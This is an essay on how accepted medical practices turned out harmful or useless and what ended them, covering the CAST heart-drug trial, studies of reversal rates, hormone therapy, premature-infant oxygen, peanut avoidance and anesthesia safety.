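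Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Those whose extra beats fell by at least 80 percent then entered the main trial, where the researchers randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or take an identical-looking placebo. This mattered because patients whose beats are easy to suppress may simply have healthier hearts. Sensible Medicine's *Most Important* describes how its author suggested something similar as a young hospital doctor before the trial, when specialists chose drugs by whether they suppressed a patient's arrhythmia, and how the specialists did not welcome the idea. Comparing patients who responded to the drugs with those who did not would have made the drugs look better than they were. In CAST, the patients in both groups had responded, so the groups differed only in who kept taking the drug.

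The safety board saw its first results in September 1988, with the two groups labeled only Drug X and Drug Y. Three of 576 patients had died suddenly in one group and 19 of 571 in the other. The board thought the numbers were too small to act on, chose not to find out which group was which, and planned to meet again in six months. Those figures would have crossed its threshold for harm, but hospital reports were running late. With every death counted, the figures would have been 10 and 22, which would not have crossed it. By January the gap had widened. In March the board learned which group was taking the drugs, and in April 1989 it stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial.

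*Preliminary report* (August 1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 (7.7 percent) had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The death rate on the drugs was about 2.5 times as high, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 4.5. Deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common, with 33 cases against 9. The complete results, published in 1991, covered 1,498 patients and were much the same. On the drugs, 63 of 755 patients had died or been revived after a cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Excluding the patients who were revived, 56 had died on the drugs and 25 on placebo.

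Moricizine works differently, and the few patients taking it had been doing slightly better than those on placebo, so the researchers continued with that drug alone. They also began giving half the patients a placebo for the first two weeks. Until then, every patient had started on an active drug, so nobody could tell whether the drugs were killing people in the first few days. By the final count, 17 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died in the first two weeks. The researchers ended the trial in 1991.

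The result applied to more than the three drugs tested in CAST. *Effects of Prophylactic Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (1993) pooled 138 trials of all kinds of heart-rhythm drugs, with 98,000 patients. Of the 11,712 patients assigned to class I drugs, the broad family that includes those three, 660 died, compared with 571 in a comparison group of about the same size.

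### What one cardiologist could have noticed

The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 90 percent of heart attack survivors on encainide or flecainide were alive after one year, compared with 95 percent on placebo. A cardiologist with thirty such patients should therefore expect about three deaths a year with the drugs and one or two without them, a difference of one or two patients.

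Chance easily hides a difference that small. Without the drug, about 19 percent of such cardiologists would see three or more deaths in a year. With it, about 18 percent would see one death or none, and might well praise the drug to colleagues. Even if a cardiologist saw exactly three deaths, suspected the drug, and somehow knew that the normal death rate in these patients was 5 percent, that result would be only about 1.9 times as likely if the drug doubled the death rate as if it had no effect. A cardiologist who had initially put the chance that the drug was this deadly at 5 percent should have raised it to about 9 percent.

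In practice the cardiologist would not have known the normal death rate for these patients. The NHLBI put the rate for the first year after a heart attack at 8 to 15 percent. The 10 percent of patients who died on the drugs fell within that range, so a careful doctor who checked a year's results against the standard figures would have found nothing wrong. But the patients in CAST were healthier than average. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports that only 3.9 percent of those on placebo died within a year, a low rate compared with earlier studies. Only a comparison with the placebo group could show that far fewer of the patients on the drugs should have died.

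A researcher needs about 435 patients in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent by the usual statistical standard. A cardiologist treating thirty patients a year would have needed more than fourteen years to treat that many, and would also have had to follow as many similar untreated patients. Pooling records from many doctors would not have been enough without records of comparable untreated patients. Pratt and Moye note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients, which had given no sign of the danger.

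Like the surgeons who counted recurrences near the scar, the cardiologist got quick feedback on the wrong outcome. Heart monitors showed within days that the extra beats had gone, and about 27 of the 30 patients survived each year.

### How many people the drugs killed

The journalist Thomas Moore wrote in *Deadly Medicine* that more than 50,000 people had died from antiarrhythmic drugs in the two years when CAST was enrolling patients. *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States at the peak. A crude calculation for the two CAST drugs gives a lower figure of about 10,000 deaths a year, assuming that all 200,000 people taking them faced the extra 5 percent risk that the trial found. But many of those people had never had a heart attack, and nobody knows whether the drugs were as dangerous for them.

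*Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) tested Moore's claim against national statistics. The American death rate from coronary disease fell steadily from 1982 to 1991. It did not rise above the trend when the drugs arrived, or drop below it after CAST, when their sales fell by 75 percent. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the data rule out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

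This is a good reason to doubt the highest estimates for the new drugs, but it does not show that the class as a whole was safe. Anderson and colleagues also found that total sales of class I drugs fell slightly in the two years before CAST, so doctors were mostly switching patients from older drugs to newer ones. If the older drugs were killing people too, as the pooled trials suggest, the switch would have barely changed the national death rate. The drugs could have killed anywhere from a few thousand people to the tens of thousands that Moore claimed. Such wide disagreement among experts also shows how poorly national statistics can reveal harm from a treatment when the disease it treats already kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

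### Whether the famous cases are typical

Counting every test of an accepted medical practice, and how many practices failed, shows how common failure is better than a list of disasters does, since the same few cases appear on most lists. Such a count would also address critics of evidence-based medicine, who have argued that these cases are exceptions and that penicillin and longer lives are better evidence of how well doctors do.

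For *A decade of reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues read all 2,044 original articles that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 tested one that doctors were already using. In 146 of the 363 (40 percent), the established practice did no better than an older or lesser treatment, which researchers call a medical reversal. Another 138 (38 percent) confirmed the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

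*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) was broader, but included only randomized trials. It covered two journals from 2003 to 2017 and a third from 2011 to 2017. Of 3,017 trials of medical practices, 1,644 tested an established one, and 415 of those seemed to reverse it. The researchers excluded 19 of the 415 because systematic reviews of all the evidence disagreed, which left 396. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* later applied similar methods to cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

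| Count | Tests of established practices | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 363 | 146 (40%) |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 (24%) |
| *The frequency of medical reversals* | 495 | 64 (13%) |

These figures are less reliable than they look. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if they could show that anyone used it outside a trial, so some of the 396 were never common. Systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of them. They also counted trials rather than practices, and two of the twenty examples that the article describes in detail concern the same operation, bypass surgery on a beating heart. Another example is a trial of breast screening for women in their forties, in which women who were offered screening had 17 percent fewer deaths from breast cancer, a difference that chance could explain. The trial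 did not rule out a benefit, and in 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force went back to recommending screening from the age of 40.

Most reversals are also much milder than CAST. In about twelve of the twenty examples, treated patients did about as well as untreated ones. Hip protectors did not prevent broken hips, and nicotine patches did not help pregnant women stop smoking. Useless treatments waste money and can delay better ones, but they are not disasters. In seven other examples, treated patients did clearly worse in some way. Stroke patients who wore compression stockings had as many blood clots as those who did not, and more side effects. People whose hearts had stopped were less likely to recover with their brains intact if paramedics used a chest-compression machine instead of their hands. The remaining example, hormone therapy, had both good and bad effects. Only one of the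 twenty summaries, for one of the two bypass trials, describes a clear increase in deaths. The examples were chosen for variety, so the proportions are only a rough guide, but they suggest that accepted treatments turn out to be useless more often than harmful, and that few are deadly.

In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective according to high quality evidence*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022) asked how many treatments have strong evidence in their favor. They drew a random sample of 2,428 reviews published from 2008 to 2021 by Cochrane, an organization that gathers and grades medical evidence. The sample contained 1,567 treatments that researchers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. Only 87 (5.6 percent) met all three of the study's conditions: high-quality evidence on the main outcome, a statistically significant benefit,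 and a judgment by the reviewers that the treatment worked.

For most of the other 94 percent, the evidence was too weak to show whether they work. The figures on harm are more worrying for the competence argument. The reviews measured harms for only 577 of the 1,567 treatments. They found statistically significant harm in 127, which is 8 percent of all the treatments but 22 percent of those measured for harm. Many of these harms are side effects that patients would gladly accept in return for the benefit, but the reviews had no figures on harm for nearly two thirds of the treatments.

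None of these collections is a random sample of what doctors do. Researchers seldom run a trial of something that obviously works, such as setting a broken leg or giving insulin to a child with type 1 diabetes. They test practices that somebody doubts, and editors of leading journals favor surprising results. Both habits make medicine look worse than it is. Suppose, for example, researchers had tested only one in ten accepted practices and all the untested ones worked. The share of all accepted practices that were no better than less treatment would then be between 1 and 4 percent, instead of 13 to 40 percent.

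There is also a bias in the other direction, because when everyone in a field is sure that a practice works, hardly anyone will pay for a trial of it, and some will call the trial unethical. Researchers are therefore least likely to test the errors that everyone shares. CAST took place because the NHLBI was willing to test a belief that most cardiologists held, and the trials of infant anesthesia and of less extensive breast surgery also depended on a few people who doubted what their colleagues took for granted. No one knows how many such beliefs remain untested.

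These cases were chosen for their severity, but the kind of error they illustrate is common. When researchers tested accepted practices properly, between about one in eight and two in five were no better than doing less. Skilled professionals had adopted those practices in good faith, and in most cases kept using them without noticing that they were no better.

### Hormone therapy at menopause

Doctors can also go wrong by applying trial results too widely. In the 1990s more than one in four American women took estrogen, alone or with another hormone, progestin, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). The drugs relieve hot flashes and other symptoms of menopause, and doctors also expected them to prevent heart disease and dementia. Much of the evidence came from studies in which women who chose hormones had fewer heart attacks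 than women who did not, but the women who chose them also tended to be healthier and better off to begin with.

The Women's Health Initiative tested the idea in two randomized trials with more than 26,000 women in total. In 2002 the researchers stopped the trial of estrogen with progestin early. Compared with placebo, every 10,000 women who took the combination for a year had 7 more cases of coronary heart disease, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer broken hips. These risks are small for any one woman, and a doctor with a few dozen patients on hormones could not have noticed them, but across millions of women they meant thousands of extra illnesses a year.

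Prescriptions collapsed, and in 2003 the FDA added a black-box warning, its most serious kind, to the labels. JoAnn Manson, one of the trials' leading investigators, said of the warning, "It scares everyone away". But the women in the trials were 63 years old on average, as Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy* (2025) points out. Most women who want relief from hot flashes are about a decade younger and start with a much lower risk of heart disease and stroke. Later analyses found that the balance of risks and benefits depended on age. OPB reports that prescriptions fell sharply among younger women too, and many of them presumably put up with severe symptoms because of a risk that the researchers had measured mainly in older women.

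The main conclusion has held up better than the warning. In 2013 Manson and colleagues reviewed the full results and still advised against using hormones to prevent chronic disease. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count this among their 396 reversals and cite a 2015 review that found no effect on deaths from all causes. The later revision concerned which women the risks applied to and how prominently a label should warn them.

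On November 10, 2025, the FDA announced that it would remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from hormone therapy for menopause. Products containing only estrogen will keep a warning about cancer of the womb lining (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapy for menopause*). The agency acted on the recommendation of an expert panel it convened in July (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause*). Some doctors supported the change, but others worried that the process was flawed (Perrone, 2025, *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*). The American Society of Clinical Oncology warned that women who have had breast cancer should still not take hormones that circulate through the whole body (quoted by Consultant360). In 2026 the FDA approved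 new labels for the first six products, after 29 companies had submitted changes.

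## What ended the harmful practices

Doctors eventually gave up nearly all of these practices, and a defender of the competence argument could cite that as support. How much it supports the argument depends on why they stopped. Skill is reassuring if skilled people usually notice and correct their own mistakes in the course of their work. But if doctors usually stopped because of a trial that few of them wanted, a new drug or a regulator's order, then a field needs those things as well as skilled people.

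### The cases compared

The dates in the table are approximate, because few practices began or ended everywhere at once.

| Practice | Years in wide use | First good contrary evidence | What ended it | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloodletting for pneumonia | Antiquity to late 1800s | 1830s, suggestive only | Gradual loss of faith | Insiders |
| Unwashed hands in maternity wards | Until about 1880 | 1848 | Germ theory | Insiders, then a chemist (Pasteur) |
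| Radical mastectomy | 1890s–1970s | 1977 | Smaller operations, then a trial | Insiders, patients |
| X-rays for infants' thymus glands | 1920s–1950s | 1931 | Thyroid cancers in treated children | Insiders |
| Newborn surgery with little or no anesthesia | Start unclear, until late 1980s | 1987 | Trials, a safer drug, publicity | Insiders, parents |
| DES in pregnancy | 1940s–1971 | 1953 | Cancers in daughters, FDA warning | Insiders, a regulator |
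| Putting babies to sleep on their fronts | 1950s–about 1991 | 1970 or 1986 | National campaigns | Insiders, parents |
| Encainide and flecainide after heart attacks | 1986–1989 | 1989 | A trial | Insiders, a public research institute |
| Hormones to prevent disease after menopause | 1980s–2002 | 1998–2002 | Trials | Insiders with public funding |
| Lobotomy (brain surgery for mental illness) | 1940s–mid-1950s | 1958 | Antipsychotic drugs | Insiders, drug companies |
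| Unlimited oxygen for premature babies | 1940s–1954 | 1952–1954 | Trials | Insiders |
| Avoiding peanuts in infancy | About 1998–2015 | 2015, with doubts from 2008 | A trial | Insiders |

Doctors or medical researchers helped to end every practice in the table, so expertise was clearly necessary, but they were usually a small group.

The harmful practices ended anywhere from a few months to about thirty years after the first good evidence against them. Doctors stopped soonest after the large trials of heart drugs, hormones and oxygen, which had public backing and revealed clearly serious harm. The 1953 trial of DES was also large, but it showed only that the drug was ineffective. A dozen famous cases cannot establish which force does most to end harmful practices, so studies of each force are better evidence.

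### How quickly doctors respond to a trial

*Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) found 39 studies that measured what doctors did after evidence turned against a practice. Use of the practice fell in 36 of them. This suggests that doctors usually respond, but the count includes even small falls, and many of the studies cover the same few events. In nine of the studies, a manufacturer had taken the drug off the market, which left doctors little choice. Prescriptions for the diet drug fenfluramine did not change after reports of harm, and fell only when it was withdrawn from sale. After the FDA added a black-box warning to cisapride, a stomach drug, doctors prescribed it as often as before.

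Use fell in 25 of the 27 studies of harmful practices and in 9 of the 11 studies of useless ones. Evidence of harm may therefore reduce use more often than evidence that a practice is useless, but there are too few studies to be sure.

Some declines may not last. Cardiologists often open narrowed heart arteries with a stent, a small mesh tube. In 2007 the COURAGE trial found that patients with stable chest pain who routinely had this procedure did no better than those who started with good drug treatment. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) reports that American cardiologists performed 13 percent fewer of these procedures in the month after the trial was published, but were back to the earlier level by 2010. The rebound is disputed, since Niven and colleagues list a study in which the decline lasted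 for up to two years.

Prasad and Ioannidis also describe how defenders revive a practice after a bad result. They emphasize a subgroup that seemed to benefit, switch to a less important outcome, or run a new trial against a weaker alternative. In 2012 supporters of stents welcomed a trial called FAME 2, in which patients with stents needed fewer later procedures to reopen arteries but did not have fewer heart attacks or deaths. Prasad and Ioannidis calculate that doctors had to place 10 stents in FAME 2 to prevent one later procedure, compared with 12 in COURAGE, so the two trials largely agreed. Their article is an opinion piece, and they accept that some subgroups do benefit. But a profession can use the same skills that let it run good trials to find reasons for discounting them.

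Other practices fade slowly. An episiotomy is a cut that widens the vaginal opening during birth. Studies since 1984 had found that routine episiotomies help neither mothers nor babies. Howard and Hockenberry (2019) examined 1.7 million births in Pennsylvania and found that the average doctor still made the cut in 54 percent of vaginal births in 1994, and in 13 percent by 2010. A doctor ten years older than a colleague made it in about 6 more births per hundred. *Cognitive Inertia and Technological Abandonment in Medicine* (2014), an earlier conference paper by the same economists, attributes the delay to beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence.

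Doctors can also change their practice quickly without being ordered to. A prominent trial had favored cesarean sections for breech babies, those positioned to come out bottom or feet first, but its conclusion was later overturned. DeCicca, Isabelle and Malak (2024), in *How Do Physicians Respond to New Medical Research?*, estimate that cesareans for breech births then fell by 15 to 23 percent, while cesareans overall were rising. The change came before any mandatory policy or professional guideline, and younger doctors changed the most.

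Income seems to matter too. Bekelis, Skinner and colleagues (2017), in *De-adoption and exnovation in the use of carotid revascularization*, followed 9,158 American doctors who opened blocked neck arteries to prevent strokes. Trials comparing the procedure with drug treatment had raised doubts about who should have it, and over about six years these doctors reduced their use of it by 38 percent. Cardiologists, for whom it was a small part of their work, cut back by 78 percent, and vascular surgeons, who depended on it most, by 32 percent. The surgeons may also have had more patients who needed it. But *Selective Hearing*, by Howard, David and Hockenberry, found a similar pattern in Florida. After a trial showed that a common knee operation did not help patients with arthritis, doctors there performed it less often, but the decline was smaller at surgery centers that doctors owned. According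 to Brown University, the political scientist Eric Patashnik and his colleagues studied the same operation and concluded that treatments can remain the standard of care for decades after evidence has contradicted them.

### A better treatment

Lobotomy declined mainly because another treatment replaced it. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the operation, which cut connections in the brain's frontal lobes, in 1935 and shared the 1949 Nobel Prize for it. American surgeons performed roughly 40,000 lobotomies. Asylums had little else to offer their most disturbed patients, and some patients did become calmer, though many also lost initiative and judgment. A British survey covered about 10,000 patients who had the operation between 1942 and 1954, but it had no comparison group. It classed 41 percent as recovered or greatly improved, and 4 percent had died.

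In 1952 two Paris psychiatrists, Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker, reported that a new drug, chlorpromazine, calmed psychotic patients. It went on sale in the United States in 1954, and lobotomy soon became rare. Careful studies from 1958 and 1964 compared patients who had had the operation with similar patients who had not, and found little sign that it helped people leave the hospital. Most psychiatrists had therefore stopped using lobotomy before anyone had properly tested it.

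Doctors can switch to a rival treatment without admitting that they harmed anyone, which may explain why a rival can end a harmful practice so quickly. But its arrival is partly luck, and it can bring new harms. Chlorpromazine left some patients with lasting involuntary movements. The drug may also get too much credit for ending lobotomy, because American lobotomies peaked at about 5,000 in 1949, five years before it went on sale in the United States. Many psychiatrists had already criticized the operation, and the Soviet Union banned it in 1950.

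### Law and payment

American law did not require companies to show that new drugs worked until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, caused severe defects in about 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking the company for better evidence of safety. Congress responded to the disaster by passing a stalled drug bill that required "adequate and well-controlled" studies of effectiveness. This was an odd response to thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, but it addressed the much more common problem of drugs that did not work.

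The law also applied to drugs the FDA had approved since 1938, and reviewing them gave an unusually broad measure of how often doctors had been prescribing drugs that did not work. By 1984 the review had covered 3,443 products, and the agency had judged 1,051 of them, or 31 percent, ineffective. Many were minor variants or combinations of the same ingredients, so this does not mean that 31 percent of all drugs were useless. But doctors had prescribed many of these ineffective products for years and had not stopped on their own.

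The review was slow, and its panels were sometimes reluctant to call a drug ineffective. In 1967, 14 years after the Chicago trial, an expert panel still rated DES "possibly effective" for preventing miscarriage. The law also does not cover surgery or advice to parents. Even for drugs, how well it protects patients depends on what regulators accept as proof. The FDA approved encainide and flecainide because they reduced extra heartbeats, which it accepted as a benefit.

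Requiring proof also has a drawback. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs from about 40 a year to about 16, and that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones. Other economists replied that the decline had begun before the law passed.

Those who pay for treatment can impose a similar test. In 2005 the FDA allowed the sale of a stent for narrowed arteries in the brain based on one study with no comparison group. Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, announced in 2006 that it would pay for the stent only within a randomized trial, and it kept that rule in 2008 despite pressure from the manufacturer. In the trial, whose results were reported in 2011, 14.7 percent of patients who received the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8 percent of those on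 drug treatment. Prasad and Ioannidis estimate that only a few hundred Americans had received the brain stent, whereas millions had received heart stents for stable chest pain. Nobody therefore had to persuade thousands of doctors to stop using the brain stent.

### Patients and parents

Patients and their families rarely produced the decisive evidence, but they sometimes pointed researchers toward it or made it hard to ignore. The mother of one of the young women with vaginal cancer in Boston asked a doctor whether the DES she had taken could be the cause, before he and his colleagues made the connection. Rose Kushner, a journalist with breast cancer, campaigned in the 1970s against radical mastectomy and against removing a breast while the patient was still unconscious from the biopsy. She was the only lay member of a 1979 government panel that advised against radical mastectomy as the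 standard operation. In Britain, the television presenter Anne Diamond, whose son died of SIDS in July 1991, pressed the government to warn parents about putting babies to sleep on their fronts, and it began its campaign that December.

It is hard to tell how much difference these people made, since surgeons were already abandoning the radical mastectomy and researchers had already published strong evidence on sleeping position. Patients also campaign for treatments that do not work. In the 1990s, many American women with breast cancer sued to make insurers pay for high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants, which later proved no better than ordinary chemotherapy in trials.

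### New generations

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they are convinced. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. The study covered 452 eminent researchers who died while still active, at an average age of 61, and compared 3,076 of their narrow research fields with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientists had not died.

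After a leading scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the field than the comparison would predict, while non-collaborators published 8.6 percent more. The increase was largest for the most influential work, with the number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1 percent for citations rising by about 38 percent. Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the field before, so they were not established rivals.

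The stars had seldom kept others out by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on government panels that judge grant applications, and only three had recently edited a journal. More outsiders arrived after the deaths of the most eminent stars, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous figure. In some fields, the star's close collaborators may have continued to discourage newcomers.

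This is good evidence that eminent scientists affect which ideas other people pursue. It is much weaker evidence that their deaths correct errors, because the new papers did not necessarily contradict what the field believed, and a separate measure suggested that they rarely disrupted it. A new generation corrects an error only if somebody teaches it something different. William Halsted died in 1922, but surgeons he had never met kept performing his operation for another fifty years because they had learned it as students.

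Older doctors are not always the last to change. They were slower to give up episiotomies, but in a study by Bekelis and colleagues, doctors with more than 25 years of experience cut back on neck artery procedures more than those with less than 12.

### Oxygen and blindness in premature babies

In the 1940s American hospitals began keeping premature babies in new incubators that held oxygen well. Extra oxygen made the babies pinker and their breathing more regular, so doctors gave it generously, often for weeks. In 1942 the Boston eye doctor Theodore Terry described a new form of blindness in premature babies, now called retinopathy of prematurity, in which scar tissue grew behind the lens. By the mid-1950s the disease had blinded about 10,000 children, and it was most common where hospitals had the best equipment.

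Researchers suspected dozens of causes, including vitamins, infections and bright light. In 1951 Kate Campbell, a pediatrician in Melbourne, reported that the disease was more common where babies received more oxygen. At a public hospital in Washington, Arnall Patz and his colleagues assigned babies alternately to high or low oxygen. Seven of the 28 babies on high oxygen developed severe eye disease, compared with none of the 37 on low oxygen. Some nurses reportedly turned up the oxygen at night for babies in the low group because they thought the experiment was endangering those babies.

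A larger trial began at 18 hospitals in July 1953. For the first three months, researchers gave one third of the babies the usual generous amount of oxygen and the rest only as much as their condition seemed to require. Lasting eye damage was more than three times as common among the babies who received the usual amount, while death rates were similar. The researchers announced the results in 1954, hospitals quickly cut back on oxygen, and the epidemic of blindness subsided.

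But the trial enrolled only babies who had survived their first 48 hours, so it could not show how restricting oxygen affected babies in their first two days, when many of the deaths occur. Doctors restricted oxygen during those two days anyway. Many treated 40 percent as a ceiling, even for babies whose lungs were too sick to absorb enough oxygen at that concentration.

In 1960 two Johns Hopkins doctors, Mary Ellen Avery and Ella Oppenheimer, reported that deaths from the main lung disease of premature babies had risen at their hospital since doctors began restricting oxygen. In 1973 the British physiologist Kenneth Cross used national figures for deaths on the first day of life to estimate that about 16 babies had died for every one whose sight was saved. His estimate is fragile because it depends on two assumptions: that first-day deaths would otherwise have kept falling as they had before,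 and that restricting oxygen caused the whole shortfall in that decline.

Modern trials make the trade-off more credible. A 2018 analysis pooled five trials in which researchers assigned nearly 5,000 extremely premature babies to a lower or slightly higher target for blood oxygen. In the lower-target group, 19.9 percent died, compared with 17.1 percent in the higher-target group, but fewer needed treatment for eye disease (10.9 percent against 14.9 percent). Because the two targets differed only slightly, these trials cannot measure how many babies died from oxygen restriction in the 1950s, but they do show that giving less oxygen can protect sight while increasing deaths.

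The overcorrection resembled the original error because doctors again judged oxygen treatment by only some of its effects. They had looked at the babies' color and breathing when they gave too much, and they looked at the babies' eyes when they gave too little.

### Peanuts in infancy

In 1998, as peanut allergy became more common, the British health department advised that babies from families with allergies should not eat peanuts until the age of three. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice in 2000. *Early Allergen Introduction in Delaware* attributes this advice to a belief that early contact with a food could trigger an allergy to it. Nobody had tested this belief in a trial, and by 2008 studies of children's diets had found no benefit from waiting. Britain withdrew its advice in 2009, according to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*, but for several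 years parents had no firm recommendation to replace it.

The idea that avoidance might cause allergies came partly from comparing Britain with Israel. British researchers found that Jewish children in Britain were about ten times as likely to have a peanut allergy as Jewish children in Israel. *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* explains that the British children typically avoided peanuts, while Israeli parents often gave babies Bamba, a puffed corn snack made with peanut butter. The groups' similar ancestry made a genetic explanation less likely, but their lives differed in many other ways, so the researchers needed a trial.

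That trial, called LEAP, enrolled 640 British babies between 4 and 11 months old who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. Researchers excluded another 76 whose skin tests suggested they were probably already allergic to peanuts. They randomly assigned the 640 babies either to avoid peanuts until age five or to eat the equivalent of about 24 grams of peanuts a week. They then tested the children for peanut allergy, usually by giving them peanut under supervision.

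*Dietary Intervention during Weaning and Development of Food Allergy* reported in 2015 that, among the 530 children whose first skin test showed no reaction, 13.7 percent of those who avoided peanuts were allergic at age five, compared with 1.9 percent of those who ate them. Among the 98 who had reacted slightly, the figures were 35.3 and 10.6 percent. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*, a joint statement by medical societies, reports that about one allergy was prevented for every seven high-risk babies who ate peanuts. One explanation is that the immune system learns to tolerate a food that arrives through the gut, but may treat it as a threat if it first arrives through broken skin, as it can in a baby with eczema.

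The cardiologist Mandrola (2025), in *The 10-year Anniversary of Medical Experts Biggest Flub*, blames groupthink and hubris for the experts' advice on peanuts. He notes that this advice was about seven times worse than the alternative, whereas the CAST drugs were only 2.6 times worse than placebo. His ratio is correct, but the comparison exaggerates the harm, because peanut allergies rarely kill and the CAST drugs often did. The charge of hubris is only partly fair, because although experts gave confident advice without a trial, they withdrew it within about ten years, and other allergy specialists ran the trial that reversed it.

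American guidelines began recommending early peanuts for high-risk babies in 2015 and extended the advice to most others in 2017. Gabryszewski, Dudley and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy*, used the records of American pediatric practices to check whether allergies then became less common. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention*, a 2026 review, reports that the share of young children with a recorded peanut allergy fell from 0.79 percent before the guidelines to 0.53 percent after the first and 0.45 percent after the second. The American Academy of Pediatrics reports a somewhat smaller decline of 27.2 percent among children up to age three.

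These comparisons cannot rule out the effects of other changes over the same years, such as in how doctors diagnose allergies. An expert quoted by HCPLive (2025) warns that the medical practices studied may not represent the whole country and that later studies should test children directly. The records also seem to miss some allergies, since CBS News' *Peanut allergy study finds babies should be retested* (November 2026) reports that about one in 50 American children has a peanut allergy.

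Evidence from elsewhere is less encouraging. Australian researchers tested samples of one-year-olds before and after their country's advice changed. Far more babies were eating peanuts after the change, but the rate of peanut allergy had fallen only from 3.1 to 2.6 percent, a difference that chance could explain. *Rising trends in infant ER encounters for food-induced allergic reactions* reports that infants' emergency visits for reactions to food have increased since the change. This doesn't necessarily mean more children are becoming allergic, because babies who try a food earlier also have their first reaction earlier. The trial is strong evidence that eating peanuts early protects high-risk babies, but it is still unclear how much the new advice has reduced allergies in the whole population.

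### How anesthesiologists made surgery safer

Anesthesiology is the best example here of a profession that corrected itself. Henry Beecher and Donald Todd studied about 600,000 operations at ten American hospitals and reported in 1954 that anesthesia was the main cause of the patient's death in about 1 in 2,700 of them. *Litigation in Anesthesia and Intensive Care Units* credits their study with establishing anesthesia deaths as a public health problem.

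In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, borrowed a method from aviation research. He and his colleagues asked anesthesia staff to describe mistakes and equipment failures that had harmed a patient or could have done so. Their 1978 report covered 359 preventable incidents, 82 percent of which involved human error. In one common problem, a breathing tube came loose from the machine and nobody noticed. Near misses are far more common than deaths, so counting them gave anesthesiologists much faster feedback.

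Outsiders then made the problem urgent. According to a 1982 television documentary, anesthesia accidents would kill or brain-damage 6,000 Americans that year. Anesthesiologists were paying high malpractice premiums because they made up about 3 percent of insured doctors but accounted for about 11 percent of the money paid to injured patients. Harvard's teaching hospitals, which shared an insurer, adopted minimum monitoring standards in 1985. An anesthesiologist had to stay in the room throughout the operation, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and continuously monitor breathing and circulation. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards the next year.

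Insurers also let researchers study their files on settled claims, and the researchers judged that better monitoring could have prevented about a third of the injuries. Pulse oximeters and capnographs seemed especially useful. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and measures oxygen in the blood. A capnograph detects carbon dioxide in the breath, so it can show within seconds that a tube has gone into the stomach instead of the lungs. By 2005 anesthesiologists were paying less for malpractice insurance, after inflation, than they had twenty years earlier.

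The most famous figures come from a 1999 report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. It said anesthesia deaths had fallen from 2 in 10,000 in the early 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or 300,000. In 2002 the anesthesiologist Robert Lagasse challenged this with data from two New York hospital systems, where the rate was still about 1 in 13,000. *Pediatric Anesthesia Specialty Societies and Multi-Institutional Collaborations* reports a fall from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 13,000, but over fifty years. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*, a survey at one teaching hospital, finds that most recent studies report fewer than 1 death in 10,000, two or three times better than in the 1980s.

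Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count different patients and deaths. A Harvard study of about a million fairly healthy patients between 1976 and 1988 recorded five deaths due solely to anesthesia, or 1 in 200,000. Most of the operations in the study took place before the standards. Comparing that rate with an older one for all patients, including the very sick, makes the improvement look much larger than it was. *Critical Incident Reporting in Anaesthesia* notes that the patient's illness and the surgeon's skill often obscure what the anesthetic contributed. Hospitals' reported incident rates range from 0.28 to 12.1 percent of cases, partly because hospitals define incidents differently.

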